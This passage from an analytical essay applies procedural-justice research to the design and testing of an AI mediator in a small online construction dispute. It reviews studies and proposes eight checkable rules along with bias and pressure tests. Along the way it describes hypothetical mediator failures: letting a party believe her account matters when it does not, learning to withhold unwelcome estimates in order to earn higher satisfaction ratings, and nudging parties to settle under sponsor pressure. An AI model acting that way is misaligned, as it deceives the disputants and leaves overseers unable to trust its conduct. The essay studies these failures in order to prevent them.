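Most of this evidence concerns people with power over the result, such as judges, arbitrators, police officers and employers. MacCoun's review includes one direct finding on mediation. J. J. Long's 2003 study of small claims courts showed that procedure affected whether people complied with mediated outcomes. Shapiro and Brett also compared mediation with arbitration in a 1993 field study, which Hildreth and his co-authors cite as evidence that procedures offering voice increase people's sense of process control.

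The evidence on respect probably applies to mediation too, because people also mind being insulted by a mediator. The effect may be weaker, though, if Lind and Tyler are right that people care about respect as a sign of their standing with those in authority, because a human mediator whom the parties hired themselves has little authority over them. The marketplace's AI mediator has more, since it comes from the company holding the $10,000.

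Voice works differently in mediation than in arbitration. Ana would be speaking to the decision-maker in arbitration, but in mediation she has to persuade Ben. Telling her story to the mediator in a private session may satisfy her as much as a hearing would, yet it has no effect on Ben if he learns nothing of what she said, and she needs his agreement to be paid. Considering what Ana says therefore has to include asking what she wants Ben to know and passing it on in a form he will take seriously.

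The federal arbitration study closely matches one part of an AI mediator's work, because an award that either side may refuse is much like a settlement proposal from a mediator such as Adri. If litigants' decisions to accept such an award depend heavily on how fair the hearing felt, Ana's response to a proposed $3,000 may depend on how well the mediator has treated her. Designers should take this more seriously the more often their mediator proposes figures, because its good manners will then make people more likely to accept bad proposals as well as good ones.

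Ana also might not have chosen mediation if she had been free to choose. MacCoun reports that disputants tend to prefer keeping the decision in their own hands when they have strong bargaining power, when they can see a deal that benefits both sides, or when a fight would damage a relationship they need. Ana can't afford the arbitrator's fee, the $10,000 is a fixed sum, and she may never see Ben again. Thibaut and Walker thought that people in conflicts like this, where one side's gain is the other's loss, were the most likely to want a third party to decide. An AI mediator may be handling many such disputes only because it is cheap, and the parties' good opinion of it does not mean that they would have chosen it over a third party's decision.

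### AI judges and the value of a hearing

The classic studies all involved human authorities. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2021) asked whether the same features of a procedure matter when an algorithm is in charge. In two experiments, American adults each read a short story about a man called John and rated the procedure's fairness from 1 to 7.

The first experiment, with 1,710 people, used three stories in which John lost his case. He wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera that he said was damaged, bail after an arrest for marijuana possession, or a light sentence for manslaughter. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether an outsider could follow how the decision came about. They described both kinds of judge as highly competent. In the algorithm's hearing, John spoke to a computer that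 transcribed his words, and the algorithm evaluated them along with his credibility and emotions. The second experiment repeated the bail story with 5,086 people.

Readers rated the procedure lower when the judge was an algorithm than when the judge was human, by 0.47 points in the first experiment and 0.58 in the second. Averaged over both kinds of judge, a hearing raised ratings by 0.30 points in the first experiment and 0.29 in the second. A decision that an outsider could follow raised them by about as much.

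A hearing closes half the gap only if the human judge doesn't also hold one. The average ratings below follow from the researchers' analysis of the second experiment.

| | No hearing | Hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Human judge | 4.59 | 4.95 |
| Algorithm | 4.08 | 4.30 |

The algorithm trails the human by 0.52 points when neither holds a hearing and by 0.65 when both do, though the difference between these two gaps is not statistically significant. The gap narrows, to 0.29, only when the algorithm gives John a hearing and the human does not. If the algorithm also gives a decision that an outsider could follow, it draws level with a human who offers neither a hearing nor such a decision. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia call this algorithmic offsetting, meaning that more procedure makes up for the lack of a human.

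For small disputes, the uneven comparison may be the realistic one. Without an AI mediator, Ana and Ben are unlikely to get an experienced human mediator with enough time for them, and may get only an employee who skims the file, or nobody. An AI mediator that has time to hear them both out could seem fairer than that, even to people who would rather deal with a human.

The researchers also looked at why readers preferred human judges. They estimated that beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap in the second experiment and beliefs about thoroughness for 27%. Beliefs about whether the judge understood John's point of view accounted for 12%, and beliefs about whether John would feel he had a say for only 2%. These estimates assume that nothing unmeasured influenced both these beliefs and the fairness ratings, a strong assumption that the researchers acknowledge they cannot check.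 If the estimates are roughly right, people doubt an algorithm's competence more than its ability to listen, and some of that doubt should fade as the systems improve.

An AI mediator might fare better or worse than these judges. It hands down no decision, so people have less reason to worry about inaccurate decisions, but understanding each side is a larger part of a mediator's job than of a judge's. The participants were readers imagining how John was treated, with nothing at stake themselves. They took part in September 2020 and March 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and a computer that transcribes speech is a poor stand-in for a system that can ask John which photographs show the smudge. The study is good evidence that people do not dismiss a hearing before a machine as meaningless, but its exact figures are not a reliable basis for predicting how Ana would rate a mediator in 2026.

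### When being heard changes nothing

MacCoun recounts a settlement conference at which the lawyers worked out terms without their clients. The plaintiff's lawyer worried that his client would refuse, because she wanted her day in court. So the judge put on his robe, called her into an empty courtroom and sat her in the witness chair. She told her story and then agreed to the settlement.

The lawyers had already agreed the terms, so nothing she said at the hearing could change them. Her case is also closer to mediation than most of the laboratory studies, because she was free to say no and the hearing helped persuade her to say yes. On another occasion, an insurance executive asked MacCoun and a colleague how to make meetings between clients and claims adjusters more formal, hoping that fewer clients would contest their claims.

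Critics of procedural justice research see such cases as its natural use. They call the problem false consciousness, a Marxist term for a mistaken view of society that keeps people from recognizing how badly it treats them. By giving people a polite hearing, someone in power can win their loyalty while giving up little, and can draw their attention away from the outcome. MacCoun compares this with the sociologist Erving Goffman's account of how con artists "cool the mark out". After the swindle, one of them stays with the victim and helps him accept his loss, so that he goes home quietly instead of going to the police.

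The charge is serious for an AI mediator because the marketplace could give Ana unlimited time with a patient, courteous listener at almost no cost. If it did this instead of paying her share of the arbitrator's fee, she might feel better about accepting $3,000 but be just as badly off.

Defenders of the research can reply that it is arrogant to tell the plaintiff in the empty courtroom that she was fooled. The New Jersey litigants said that telling their story mattered more to them than winning, and perhaps she too got what she wanted. Some of the evidence also counts against the idea that the weakest people are the easiest to pacify. A fair procedure generally made union members readier to accept a supervisor's decision, but members from ethnic minorities who identified strongly with their own group and weakly with American society were the exception.

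MacCoun suggests approaching the question by comparing what people believe about a procedure with how it works, so that researchers don't have to decide what people ought to want. By this standard, the plaintiff's satisfaction was sound if she knew that the terms were settled and simply wanted a judge to hear her, but not if she thought he was weighing her story. The robe and the witness chair make that misunderstanding more likely, since a person would expect to see them at a real hearing.

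Ana might still have called the procedure fair if the mediator had told her that nothing she said would affect the figure it proposed. Lind, Kanfer and Earley's students, in a similar position, still found their procedure fair to some extent, which shows that a candid explanation does not remove the whole effect of being heard. But a mediator that lets Ana believe her account matters when it doesn't is deceiving her, even if she would have been nearly as content with the truth.

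### Whether empty voice backfires

People may notice when their chance to speak is a sham. The psychologist Robert Folger and his colleagues identified a frustration effect, in which people who have had their say and still get a bad result resent it more than people who had no say. One trigger is learning that others also think the result unfair. Avery and Quiñones found in 2002 that speaking up made a procedure seem less fair when people thought their words had little influence. If effects like these were dependable, a sponsor would have a selfish reason to let what people say influence the result.

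Hildreth and his co-authors give another reason to expect trouble. In their first experiment, 129 students listed uses for a cardboard box and were told that those a judge rated in the more creative half would win $5. Some could explain in writing why their ideas deserved to win, while the rest wrote about their home towns. Before hearing the result, those who could make their case were more confident of winning, although half of any group had to lose. A second experiment, with 355 people, had the same result.

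Yet this confidence did not explain why they thought the procedure fairer. In the second experiment, average fairness ratings on an eight-point scale were 6.58 for people with voice, 6.28 for people who never heard that voice was possible, and 6.09 for people who knew they were missing out on it. Feeling valued and respected helped explain the difference between the first and third groups, as Lind and Tyler would predict, but did not explain the difference between the first and second.

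Hildreth and colleagues' data give little support to their conclusion that empty voice is a poor way to pacify people because it raises hopes that the result then disappoints. The experiment shows that voice raised expectations, but not that this harmed the sponsor. After the results came out, people who had had voice still felt better about the experience on average than people who had not. The difference was statistically significant only among the losers, whom disappointed hopes should have made angry. However, the stakes were small, and losing $5 may not hurt enough to produce a backlash.

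In mediation, raised expectations can also do harm because the parties are free to refuse a settlement. If a good hearing makes Ana and Ben each about $600 more optimistic about what an arbitrator would decide, her minimum rises to $7,600 and his maximum falls to $7,400, so there is no longer an amount both would accept. This can happen even if the mediator is neutral and never agrees with either of them. Reminding each party that the other has had the same hearing might help, since the mistake seems to come from forgetting that others get the same advantage.

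The frustration effect is also a weaker safeguard in private online mediation than elsewhere. Workers who all get a pay cut after a consultation can talk to each other about it. But Ana doesn't know the other contractors who accepted $3,000 for nearly finished jobs, and a confidentiality clause may stop them from telling her. She can judge only from her own case, where the mediator was patient and seemed to listen. An honest sponsor therefore can't rely on complaints to reveal that voice no longer has any influence.

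### Training on satisfaction ratings

Suppose the marketplace asks both parties to rate the mediator at the end of each case and trains the model to earn higher ratings. This is a natural choice for a company, since ratings cost little to collect and arrive in large numbers.

One version of the model might read Ana's account, notice that her photographs predate the damage Ben complains of, ask Ben about the dates, and report his answer. Another might write Ana a warm and accurate summary of her account, thank her for it, and propose the figure it would have proposed anyway. Lind, Kanfer and Earley's results suggest that both would earn higher ratings than a mediator that asked her nothing. The first may score higher than the second, but it takes longer and asks Ben an unwelcome question, for which he may mark it down, so training on the ratings alone will not reliably favour it.

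Ratings may even fall when a mediator improves the procedure. In an earlier example, the mediator told both parties that an arbitrator would probably award Ana $9,000. Folger's research on discontent suggests that people are unhappiest with a poor result when they can easily imagine a better one and see little justification for the one they got. If Ana has to take $3,000 because she can't wait, she will probably rate the experience lower than if she had never heard about the $9,000. A model trained on her rating would learn to withhold such estimates.

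Courtesy also has more influence on people who cannot tell whether a result is fair. Lind and van den Bos's fairness heuristic theory holds that they judge the result by the procedure instead. In laboratory tests, voice had less influence on people who knew what others had received, or who learned their result before they learned about the procedure. A contractor who doesn't know what her claim is worth is therefore most likely to judge a $3,000 result by how pleasantly the mediator reached it.

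Asking for the ratings at a different time would change what they measure. Tyler, Huo and Lind found in 1999 that people choosing a procedure in advance look for the one that will get them the best outcome, while people looking back judge it by how well it treated them. MacCoun doubts that either view is simply correct. A survey at the end of the case measures only the view looking back. The marketplace could also ask new users which of two procedures they would want, before they know whether they will be in Ana's position or Ben's. It could survey the parties again some months later, once they have had time to find out what similar claims are worth.

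Ratings are still useful for what the parties can know. Ana is the best judge of whether the mediator was rude to her or kept misunderstanding her, and a run of low scores from contractors would be a good reason to investigate. She is a worse judge of whether her account made any difference, because she cannot see what the mediator would have done without it. She can know very little about whether the mediator was neutral, because Ben's private session is confidential. She cannot tell whether the mediator questioned him as closely as it questioned her, or assured him afterwards that he was in the right. To find out, someone has to compare what the mediator said to each of them with what its written rules required.

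## Writing the procedure as rules and testing an AI mediator against them

An instruction to be fair, neutral and respectful is too vague for anyone to show from a transcript that a mediator broke it. If the mediator asks Ben forty questions in his private session and Ana four in hers, its builder can still claim that it was fair to both. The rules have to be specific enough that someone reading the transcript can point to the message that kept or broke each one.

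Existing codes cover most of the procedure, but seldom as rules that a mediator can be tested against. The *Model Standards* of the American Arbitration Association, American Bar Association and Association for Conflict Resolution require a mediator to promote party participation, procedural fairness and mutual respect, but don't define these terms. They also distinguish what a mediator "shall" do from what she "should" do, and allow her to depart from a "should" only for very strong reasons.

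The National Center for Technology and Dispute Resolution (NCTDR) published the leading principles for settling disputes online in May 2022, jointly with the International Council for Online Dispute Resolution (ICODR). Most of the nine principles state what a platform "must" do. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted them in March 2025 for disputes over goods and services bought online, which would include Ana and Ben's. *Transaction assurance in E-commerce* (ISO 32122, 2025) repeats the text almost word for word but changes "must" to "should". A human mediator can judge whether a reason is strong enough to depart from a "should". Ben will probably argue for exceptions, and a builder who leaves that judgement to a model won't know in advance which reasons it will accept, so the rules below don't use "should".

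### Eight rules for Ana and Ben's mediator

The marketplace has some duties before the mediator writes anything. Under the ISO principles, a provider discloses who will see which data, what taking part costs and risks, and how far technology limits or generates the parties' options. Virginia Courts' *Best Practices for the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Technology* adds that mediators should get every party's informed consent to the technology and let anyone who is uncomfortable with it opt out. So before her private session opens, Ana needs to know that the mediator is software, that it acts for neither side, which marketplace staff can read what she writes, and that she can go to arbitration instead.

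She also needs to know who is responsible for it. According to Slaw's *AI and ADR Neutrals* (2026), most codes of conduct for mediators and arbitrators contain little or nothing about AI. NCTDR and ICODR issued guidance on AI in 2026, which NCTDR's *Cyberweek 2026* (2026) presents as an extension of the 2022 principles. UMass Amherst's *UMass-Based Center Issues New Guidance on AI Use in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports that the guidance calls for consistent human oversight, gives practitioners a checklist for evaluating a tool, and holds them responsible for decisions they make with AI's help. This guidance suits a human mediator who uses AI to draft a summary. No human mediator is working on Ana and Ben's case, so the marketplace has to name a staff member to take that responsibility.

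The mediator then follows eight rules.

| Rule | What the mediator does | What the transcript shows if it kept the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Makes no proposal until each party has confirmed a written summary of their case | Both confirmations come before the first proposal |
| Questions | Asks an open question about any disputed point a party has not answered, up to three times | Every gap in Ana's account or Ben's has a question next to it |
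| Reasons | Explains how each proposal deals with every point in the two summaries | Each point appears in the reasons, including those that made no difference |
| Merits | Gives any view of the merits to both parties in the same words | The same passage reaches Ana and Ben, at the same time |
| Confidences | Lets nothing from a private session reach the other party, even through the size of a proposal, without consent | Every fact Ben receives about Ana comes from the joint conversation or follows her recorded consent |
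| Honesty | States nothing it has reason to think false, names the source of any claim it passes on, and carries no claims about a party's limit | Each relayed claim has a name attached, and no message describes how far either party will go |
| Time | Gives each party three days to answer an offer and never urges anyone to accept | The times of the messages, and the absence of advice to accept or of deadlines outside the rules |
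| Respect | Comments on claims and never on character, and answers every request for a correction | No remark about a party's honesty or intelligence, and a changed text or a reason after each request |

The summary, questions and reasons rules are meant to give the parties a voice. The mediator can easily satisfy the summary rule without listening, since Ana may click "confirm" on a poor summary just to move on. The reasons rule makes a failure to listen harder to hide, because the mediator has to explain in its proposal how it weighed her photographs.

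Several of the rules tighten duties in the *Model Standards*. A mediator may not undermine self-determination for the sake of higher settlement rates or because of pressure from programme administrators and provider organisations, and the marketplace is in roughly the same position as those administrators and organisations. The ban on conveying private information covers conveying it "directly or indirectly", and "indirectly" matters a good deal once a mediator starts proposing figures.

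Many working mediators would dislike writing the procedure as rules and testing an AI mediator against them. For *MedAIting with the Mediators*, Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 professionals, 16 in the United States and five in the United Arab Emirates, with an average of 13.6 years' experience. They found that mediators often run into situations their training doesn't cover and have to improvise. A fixed rule would have stopped one workplace mediator, who said that she sometimes breaks the rules when it feels right, even in front of her boss, and that it works out beautifully.

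The eight rules leave most of her craft to her own judgment, including which questions to ask first, what options to suggest and when to change the subject. But where the rules do apply, an exception is harder to justify for a model than for her. Her boss was in the room, the parties could see her, and she was breaking a rule once. A model that made the same exception would make it in every case that looked similar, mostly in private sessions that nobody else attends.

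### What the mediator may tell Ben about Ana

Ana has asked the mediator to tell Ben that she won't go below $9,000, though she would take $7,000. The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 518* (2025) addresses such requests to lawyers who are mediating. A lawyer negotiating for Ana could make the false claim without breaking the association's model rules, because negotiators expect each other to bluff about their limits and discount what they hear. A lawyer who is mediating could not make it, because the parties know that the mediator represents neither of them and so have no reason to be on their guard.

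This departed from a footnote to a 2006 opinion, in which the association's ethics committee wrote that mediators should not face a stricter standard of truthfulness than advocates. The opinions are only advisory, as the American Arbitration Association's *Taking ABA Ethics Opinion 518 for a Test Drive* explains, and they concern lawyers. But the newer opinion's reasoning applies to software whose sponsor has told both parties it is neutral.

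Under the opinion, the mediator could still report that Ana says she won't go below $9,000, as long as it makes clear that the claim is hers and doesn't imply that it believes her. *Lawyer-Mediators and ABA Opinion 518* (Waldman, 2026) describes this as carrying a party's "dirty water" from one room to the other. The honesty rule above is stricter. A mediator that knows Ana's real limit may pass on a true claim in slightly warmer words than a bluff, even if its builder didn't intend this, and Ben may learn to tell them apart. Withholding only the bluffs would be worse, because Ben could then take any claim it did pass on as true. If the mediator passes on no claims about limits at all, Ben can't infer anything from its silence.

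Ana can still bluff in the joint conversation under her own name. If Ben asks the mediator whether she means it, or how low she would go, it replies that it never discusses either party's limit. It gives the same reply whether or not she is bluffing. As a result, when Ana really has reached her limit, she can't have the mediator confirm it, and some negotiations will fail that confirmation from a trusted neutral might have saved.

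Ideas for a settlement need different treatment from claims. Suppose Ben would like Ana to redo the tiling for a higher payment but thinks suggesting it would make him look weak. People also tend to undervalue an idea when they know it came from their opponent. Mediators have long dealt with both problems by presenting such ideas as their own, though Waldman thinks the opinion now requires them to word this carefully. An AI mediator can avoid lying by never saying where an option came from, even when the option is its own. It tells Ana that redoing the tiling is one possibility, and if she asks whether Ben thought of it, it gives the standard reply.

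The most contested part of the opinion concerns advice. A lawyer-mediator may predict how a tribunal would rule, and may give truthful information that makes it obvious whether a settlement is in a party's interest, but may not say that it is. Waldman objects that the opinion seems to reduce her job to closing cases, when she had always understood it as helping both parties to something better than their alternatives. She also doubts that forbidding mediators to state the conclusion achieves much if they may supply everything else.

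The first objection has some force in Ana's case, because she has no lawyer and telling her to consult one may not help much. The ban is still worth keeping for an AI mediator. The mediator may tell Ana and Ben, in the same words, that an arbitrator would probably award her about $9,000, but it may not add that a deal is in her interest. If it could, nobody reading the transcript could tell whether it said so because the deal was good or because the marketplace wanted the case closed.

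### How a proposal can give away a secret

A mediator that proposes the midpoint between the parties' private limits, here $7,500, can reveal both limits. If Ben knows the mediator uses this rule, he can work out Ana's limit from his own. The proposal p is half the sum of her limit a and his limit b, so a = 2p − b = 15,000 − 8,000 = 7,000. Ana can work out his limit the same way. If either of them rejects the proposal, they continue bargaining, each knowing the other's limit.

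Keeping the rule itself secret would conflict with the disclosure that ISO and ICODR call for, and it wouldn't stay secret for long from a contractor who goes through several disputes. Choosing a random figure between the two limits would hide them better, but any figure would still show Ben that Ana would accept that much, and possibly less.

The confidences rule therefore limits the mediator to proposals based on information both parties have seen. The contract price was $10,000 and the photographs in the joint conversation show a defect that would cost $1,000 to repair, so the mediator proposes $9,000 and explains why. Ben has said privately that he won't go above $8,000, but he may reconsider, since he set that limit before he knew what an arbitrator would probably award. If he refuses, the mediator goes back to carrying offers, and the two may still reach a figure between their limits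 by themselves.

A mediator that ignores the private limits will miss some deals that proposing the midpoint would have produced. Ana and Ben could instead agree to submit sealed figures and let the mediator propose the midpoint, because the *Model Standards* allow a mediator to share private information with the consent of the person who gave it. They would need to know beforehand that each could work out the other's figure from the midpoint.

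### Equal airtime or extra help

Ben has written twelve long messages and Ana two short ones. The mediator could treat them equally by giving each the same number of turns and words, or by giving Ana more help so that her case is as complete as his when the mediator makes a proposal.

The codes support both. Under the *Model Standards*, a mediator should not show partiality because of how well someone performs at the mediation. But if a party has difficulty taking part, the mediator should look for adjustments that would let them participate. Two neighbouring principles in ISO 32122 also conflict. Under the first, providers should help voices that often go unheard and keep offline privileges out of the process, while under the second they should not give benefits to any individual or group.

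Equal airtime is easy to check and hard to manipulate. It also protects Ben from questions that help Ana make her case. If the mediator asks Ana whether she took any photographs before Ben's plumber arrived, it may be giving her an argument she would never have thought of. Her own lawyer would ask questions like that, but Ben would have good reason to resent them coming from the mediator. Somebody also has to decide who needs the help. Ana's messages may be short because she finds writing hard, because she is on a building site, or because she has been through a dozen of these disputes and knows that two sentences are enough. Ben may be writing at length because he is frightened of losing $10,000. A model that guesses from spelling or dialect would be treating people according to stereotypes.

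Giving both parties equal space favours the better writer. Suppose Ben uses his space to raise five defects with dates and costs, while Ana uses hers to say five times that she did the job. The mediator will base its proposal on Ben's account because it has little else to go on, and the reasons it gives will look sound.

Under the questions rule, the mediator asks each party one question about each disputed point they haven't addressed, so it doesn't have to decide who is less articulate. If there are six disputed points, and Ben has addressed five and Ana two, Ben gets one question and Ana gets four. The numbers would be reversed if Ana had addressed five and Ben two. The questions must be open, such as what condition the tiles were in when she left, because a leading question would supply the answer. Ben will never see most of Ana's questions, so the marketplace should explain the rule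 to both of them at the start. Otherwise he may learn of the questions later and conclude that the mediator was coaching her.

Some people still won't be able to give a usable answer after three questions. The mediator can then offer a phone call, another language, help from a friend, or a human mediator. It makes the same offer to Ben if he gets stuck.

### Private sessions or an open conversation

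Working mediators disagree about how much to do in private. Thirteen of the 21 mediators Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed used private sessions to keep a negotiation going. Small claims and workplace mediators typically bring the parties together, while those who handle divorces or business disputes more often keep them apart. Many like to start with everyone present so that the parties learn to talk to each other again. One prefers to start privately because a dispute may have an unstated personal cause, as when someone quarrels about the office thermostat because a relative died of pneumonia.

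Private sessions are useful mainly because people will tell a mediator things they could not safely tell each other. Ana needs money for wages on Monday. If she says so in front of Ben, he will realise that he only has to wait. If she tells the mediator privately, it can, with her consent, suggest an option to both of them without giving the reason. Ben already accepts that she should get at least $3,000, so they could ask the marketplace to release that much today and carry on arguing about the other $7,000. In an entirely open process, they would probably never have found this option, or Ben would have learned that she was desperate for the money.

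Openness lets the parties check the mediator themselves. In a joint conversation, it can't tell Ben that the defects look serious and Ana that they look trivial. Most of the problems in Opinion 518 also arise because a mediator carries information between rooms. An AI mediator that does this may also leak secrets, since the same model holds both parties' confidences.

A builder can reduce the danger by running two copies of the model, one for Ana and one for Ben. Each copy receives only its own party's private messages and whatever the other party has agreed to release. Ben then can't get Ana's $7,000 limit out of his copy, however long he questions it. But neither copy can check whether the limits overlap, so the mediator can't tell the parties that a deal is possible.

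Ana and Ben would do better to discuss the job itself in the joint conversation and keep private sessions for money troubles, limits and anything embarrassing. Both can answer the question of whether the tiling is defective, and each has an interest in hearing what the other tells the mediator about it. This arrangement also makes the merits rule much easier to follow. It would work less well in a dispute between former spouses, especially if one is afraid of the other.

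### Tests that change one thing at a time

Simple software can check the summary and time rules by comparing message timestamps. Checking for respect requires reading the transcript. A second model can do much of that reading, with people rereading a sample in case it misses the same problems as the mediator.

Even if the mediator reasonably explains why it proposes $8,300 for Ana, a reader of the transcript can't tell whether it would have proposed $8,800 had Ben been less forceful. A tester can find out by running the same dispute twice, changing only how forceful Ben is.

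The proposal should stay the same if the tester swaps the parties' names, has Ben speak first instead of Ana, or raises Ana's private limit from $7,000 to $8,500. But it should rise if the tester adds dated photographs showing that the tiles were intact when Ana left. If the proposal doesn't change then either, the mediator is letting Ana speak without taking what she says into account, a failure that can't be detected from how fair the process feels to her.

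Swapping the parties' roles takes more care, because a contractor's facts don't fit a homeowner. The tester can write disputes in which one party has dated photographs and the other only a recollection, giving the photographs to the contractor in one version and the homeowner in the other. If contractors with photographs get 85% of the disputed sum and homeowners with photographs get 70%, the mediator is treating the same quality of evidence differently. The tester can also check for commercial favouritism by writing one version in which Ana does forty jobs a year through the marketplace, and another in which she is new and Ben is a landlord who renovates forty flats a year.

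To test whether assertiveness helps a party, the tester writes two versions of each party's messages, one long and confident and the other short and hesitant, with the same facts, evidence and offers. In the first run Ana's messages are confident and Ben's are hesitant, and in the second Ana's are hesitant and Ben's are confident. Suppose the mediator proposes $8,800 for Ana in the first run, so Ben keeps $1,200, and $8,300 in the second, so Ben keeps $1,700. Each party gets $500 more when assertive, so the tester counts the dispute as one case in which assertiveness helped.

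Suppose the tester does this with 200 disputes and assertiveness wins in 120 of them, or 60%. A model's answers vary a little from run to run, so a mediator that ignored style would still produce wins and losses, but in about equal numbers, for an expected share of 50%. The standard error, which measures how far chance alone typically moves the observed share, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The observed share is therefore about 2.8 standard errors above the expected 50%. A mediator that ignored style would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, in only about one of 200 such tests. With 50 disputes, the same 60% would be only 1.4 standard errors above the expected share, which is weak evidence that style affects the outcome.

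The calculation assumes that every dispute produced a win or a loss. If the mediator often proposes the same figure in both runs, the tester should leave those ties out of the calculation but report how many there were, because 12 wins, 8 losses and 180 ties would also give 60%. The size of the difference matters too, since the marketplace might accept an average advantage of $20 but not $500.

These scripts are fixed, so they can't show how the parties would respond to a proposal. A tester who wants to measure final settlements can have other models play Ana and Ben, but then the hesitant party may do worse simply because she gives in. To account for this, the tester can also run the same disputes without a mediator. If the assertive side comes out ahead in 70% of disputes without a mediator and 60% with one, the mediator has reduced an advantage that already existed.

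In the last test, the sponsor presses for speed. Halfway through a case, the marketplace instructs the mediator to close it today. In a milder version, it tells the mediator at the start that this week's settlement rate is 62% and the target is 80%. The tester compares these runs with the same cases run without the pressure, looking for shortened deadlines and sentences that nudge somebody towards accepting. The milder version may well be more revealing, since a builder can block a late instruction but might not think to block a statistic. Even if the mediator keeps Ana's three days in all 200 cases, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%, because a mediator that failed at that rate would get through 200 cases without a failure about one time in 20. In a marketplace with 10,000 disputes a year, that rate would mean 150 failures a year.

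All of this happens before launch. Real parties will do things that no script includes, so somebody also has to go on checking afterwards.

### What studies of AI mediators have measured

Early studies had models comment on disputes that were already over. Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that language models chose better interventions and wrote more compelling messages than people did. The study used a prepared set of disputes, so no disputants could react to the interventions or messages.

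Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, tested a model as a mediator in live disputes. They recruited 164 Americans to each play an online seller whose customer had bought a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believed the wrong one had arrived. The seller and customer had already posted bad reviews of each other. The four issues they could settle were the refund, each of the two reviews, and who would apologise. Each participant first divided 100 points among these issues to show what mattered most, and could earn up to $3 extra for a deal that matched those priorities.

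The buyer was always an AI, OpenAI's GPT-4o. Fifty-nine sellers had no mediator, 50 had a human one and 55 had an AI one. The AI mediator consisted of two models. The smaller, GPT-5-mini, read each new message and rated the need to step in from one to ten. When the rating was above seven, the larger model, GPT-5, wrote a message. The human mediators were crowd workers, not professionals. They earned a bonus of $1.50 to $3 if the parties settled, depending on how much of the possible joint gain the deal captured, and no bonus if either party walked away.

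| | No mediator | Human mediator | AI mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 59 | 50 | 55 |
| Ended without a deal | 54.2% | 58.0% | 47.3% |

Chance could easily produce the differences in this table. The gap between the human and AI mediators is about 1.1 standard errors. The AI mediator did appear to calm sellers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the negative emotion in their messages fell from 0.24 before it stepped in to 0.18 afterwards, with no significant fall when the mediator was human or when there was none. However, another model scored the emotions, and its scores agreed only moderately with people's for anger and hardly at all for fear and sadness, two of the three emotions in the measure.

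Hale and Gratch also found that the AI mediator suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. In one message, it offered a choice between a brief apology with store credit and a return with a full refund, while human mediators typically wrote that both sides would have to compromise. Where the parties' priorities differed enough for trades to help, sellers scored significantly more points with the AI. The two sides' combined points were also higher, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .056). The result is encouraging for disputes with something to trade. Ana and Ben could trade repairs and reviews, but most of their dispute concerns a fixed $10,000.

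The experiment's design limits what it can show about fair procedure. Only one disputant in each dispute was human, so it can't show whether two people would have felt that the mediator treated them alike, and Hale and Gratch report no fairness ratings from the sellers. The mediators could see both sides' priorities throughout, so they had no confidences to keep. The human mediators also had a financial incentive to get a deal, of a kind that mediators should avoid under the *Model Standards*. This makes them a poor stand-in for neutral professionals, even apart from their lack of training.

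In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) used models to play every participant. They simulated more than 14,000 mediations based on 330 civil disputes from a database run by China's Supreme People's Court. Each party could follow one of five styles, from competing to accommodating. Legal experts compared simulated mediations with human ones in 20 disputes. They preferred the simulated mediator's statement of neutrality in 25% of comparisons and never preferred the human's. On awareness of fairness during the discussion, though, they preferred the human in 25% and the simulation in 10%. The sample is very small, but the results fit the suspicion that it is easier for a model to announce neutrality than to practise it.

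The simulation has most of what the assertiveness test needs, since a researcher can assign the competing style to one side and then the other. But its main measures are whether the parties accept the result, how satisfied they are, how much they agree and how likely they are to go to court, none of which shows which side did better.

These studies don't test the summary, merits, confidences, honesty or time rules. They touch on the other three but don't show that a mediator follows them. Hale and Gratch counted how often mediators asked for evidence, but didn't check whether they asked both sides the same questions. Chen and Li's experts judged whether final solutions covered the parties' claims, which is only part of the reasons rule. Calmer sellers may have felt respected, or they may have had less to be angry about once someone offered them store credit to trade.

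## Whether a procedure can ground obligations

A tester can establish that a mediator keeps its eight rules, but not that breaking them would be wrong. Suppose Ana and Ben, tired of the mediator's questions, together ask it to drop its rule against urging anyone to accept an offer and to press each of them privately until one gives in. They ask freely, and the rule exists to protect the two of them. If the mediator refuses, someone ought to be able to explain what obligation it would have broken by agreeing.

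The explanation has to cover both whom the mediator owes its duty to and what makes the duty binding. If a man promises his neighbour that he will feed her cat, he owes the duty to the neighbour, who can release him from it, even though the cat benefits. The promise makes the duty binding. These two questions are easier to confuse with a mediator, because "the procedure" can seem to answer both.

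Even if software cannot have obligations, the company that provides it can, so "the mediator's duty" can refer to the duty of whoever is responsible for the mediator.

### Duties owed to someone

A directed duty is one that a person owes to someone in particular, who can usually waive it and is wronged if it is broken. De Kenessey (2024) gives the example of stomping on somebody's sandcastle, which is wrong and also wrongs the person who built it. Not all duties are directed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005), a rich person who gives nothing to charity may be acting wrongly, but she doesn't owe the money to any specific person.

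The encyclopedia sets out a vocabulary that the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld devised in the early twentieth century. Ana has a claim that the mediator do something if and only if the mediator has a duty to her to do it. She has a power if she can change her own or someone else's position, for example by waiving a claim. The mediator has a privilege to do something if it has no duty not to do it. Ana has an immunity if other people lack the power to change her position. If the mediator owes Ana a duty not to urge her, she can give it a privilege to urge her by waiving her claim. Ben's waiver would not remove the mediator's duty to Ana, because she has an immunity against him.

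Who a duty is owed to also matters after it has been breached. *Directed Duties and Moral Repair* argues that the person owed the duty is the proper recipient of an apology and redress, and has the power to forgive.

The philosopher Laura Valentini objects that talk of claims conflates several powers, such as the powers to demand that a duty be performed, to waive it and to enforce it, and she recommends naming the power one means. This is good advice for designing a mediator, because different people can hold these powers. Ana might be able to demand her three days, while only a regulator could enforce them and nobody could waive them. Four accounts of the mediator's duty distribute the powers differently.

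| Whom the mediator owes | Who can complain of a breach | Who can release the mediator |
|---|---|---|
| The procedure itself | Nobody | Nobody |
| Ana and Ben, each separately | Each of them | Each of them, for their own part |
| No one in particular, because the duty is to serve a purpose | Whoever has the job of enforcing the purpose | Nobody, though the purpose may allow exceptions |
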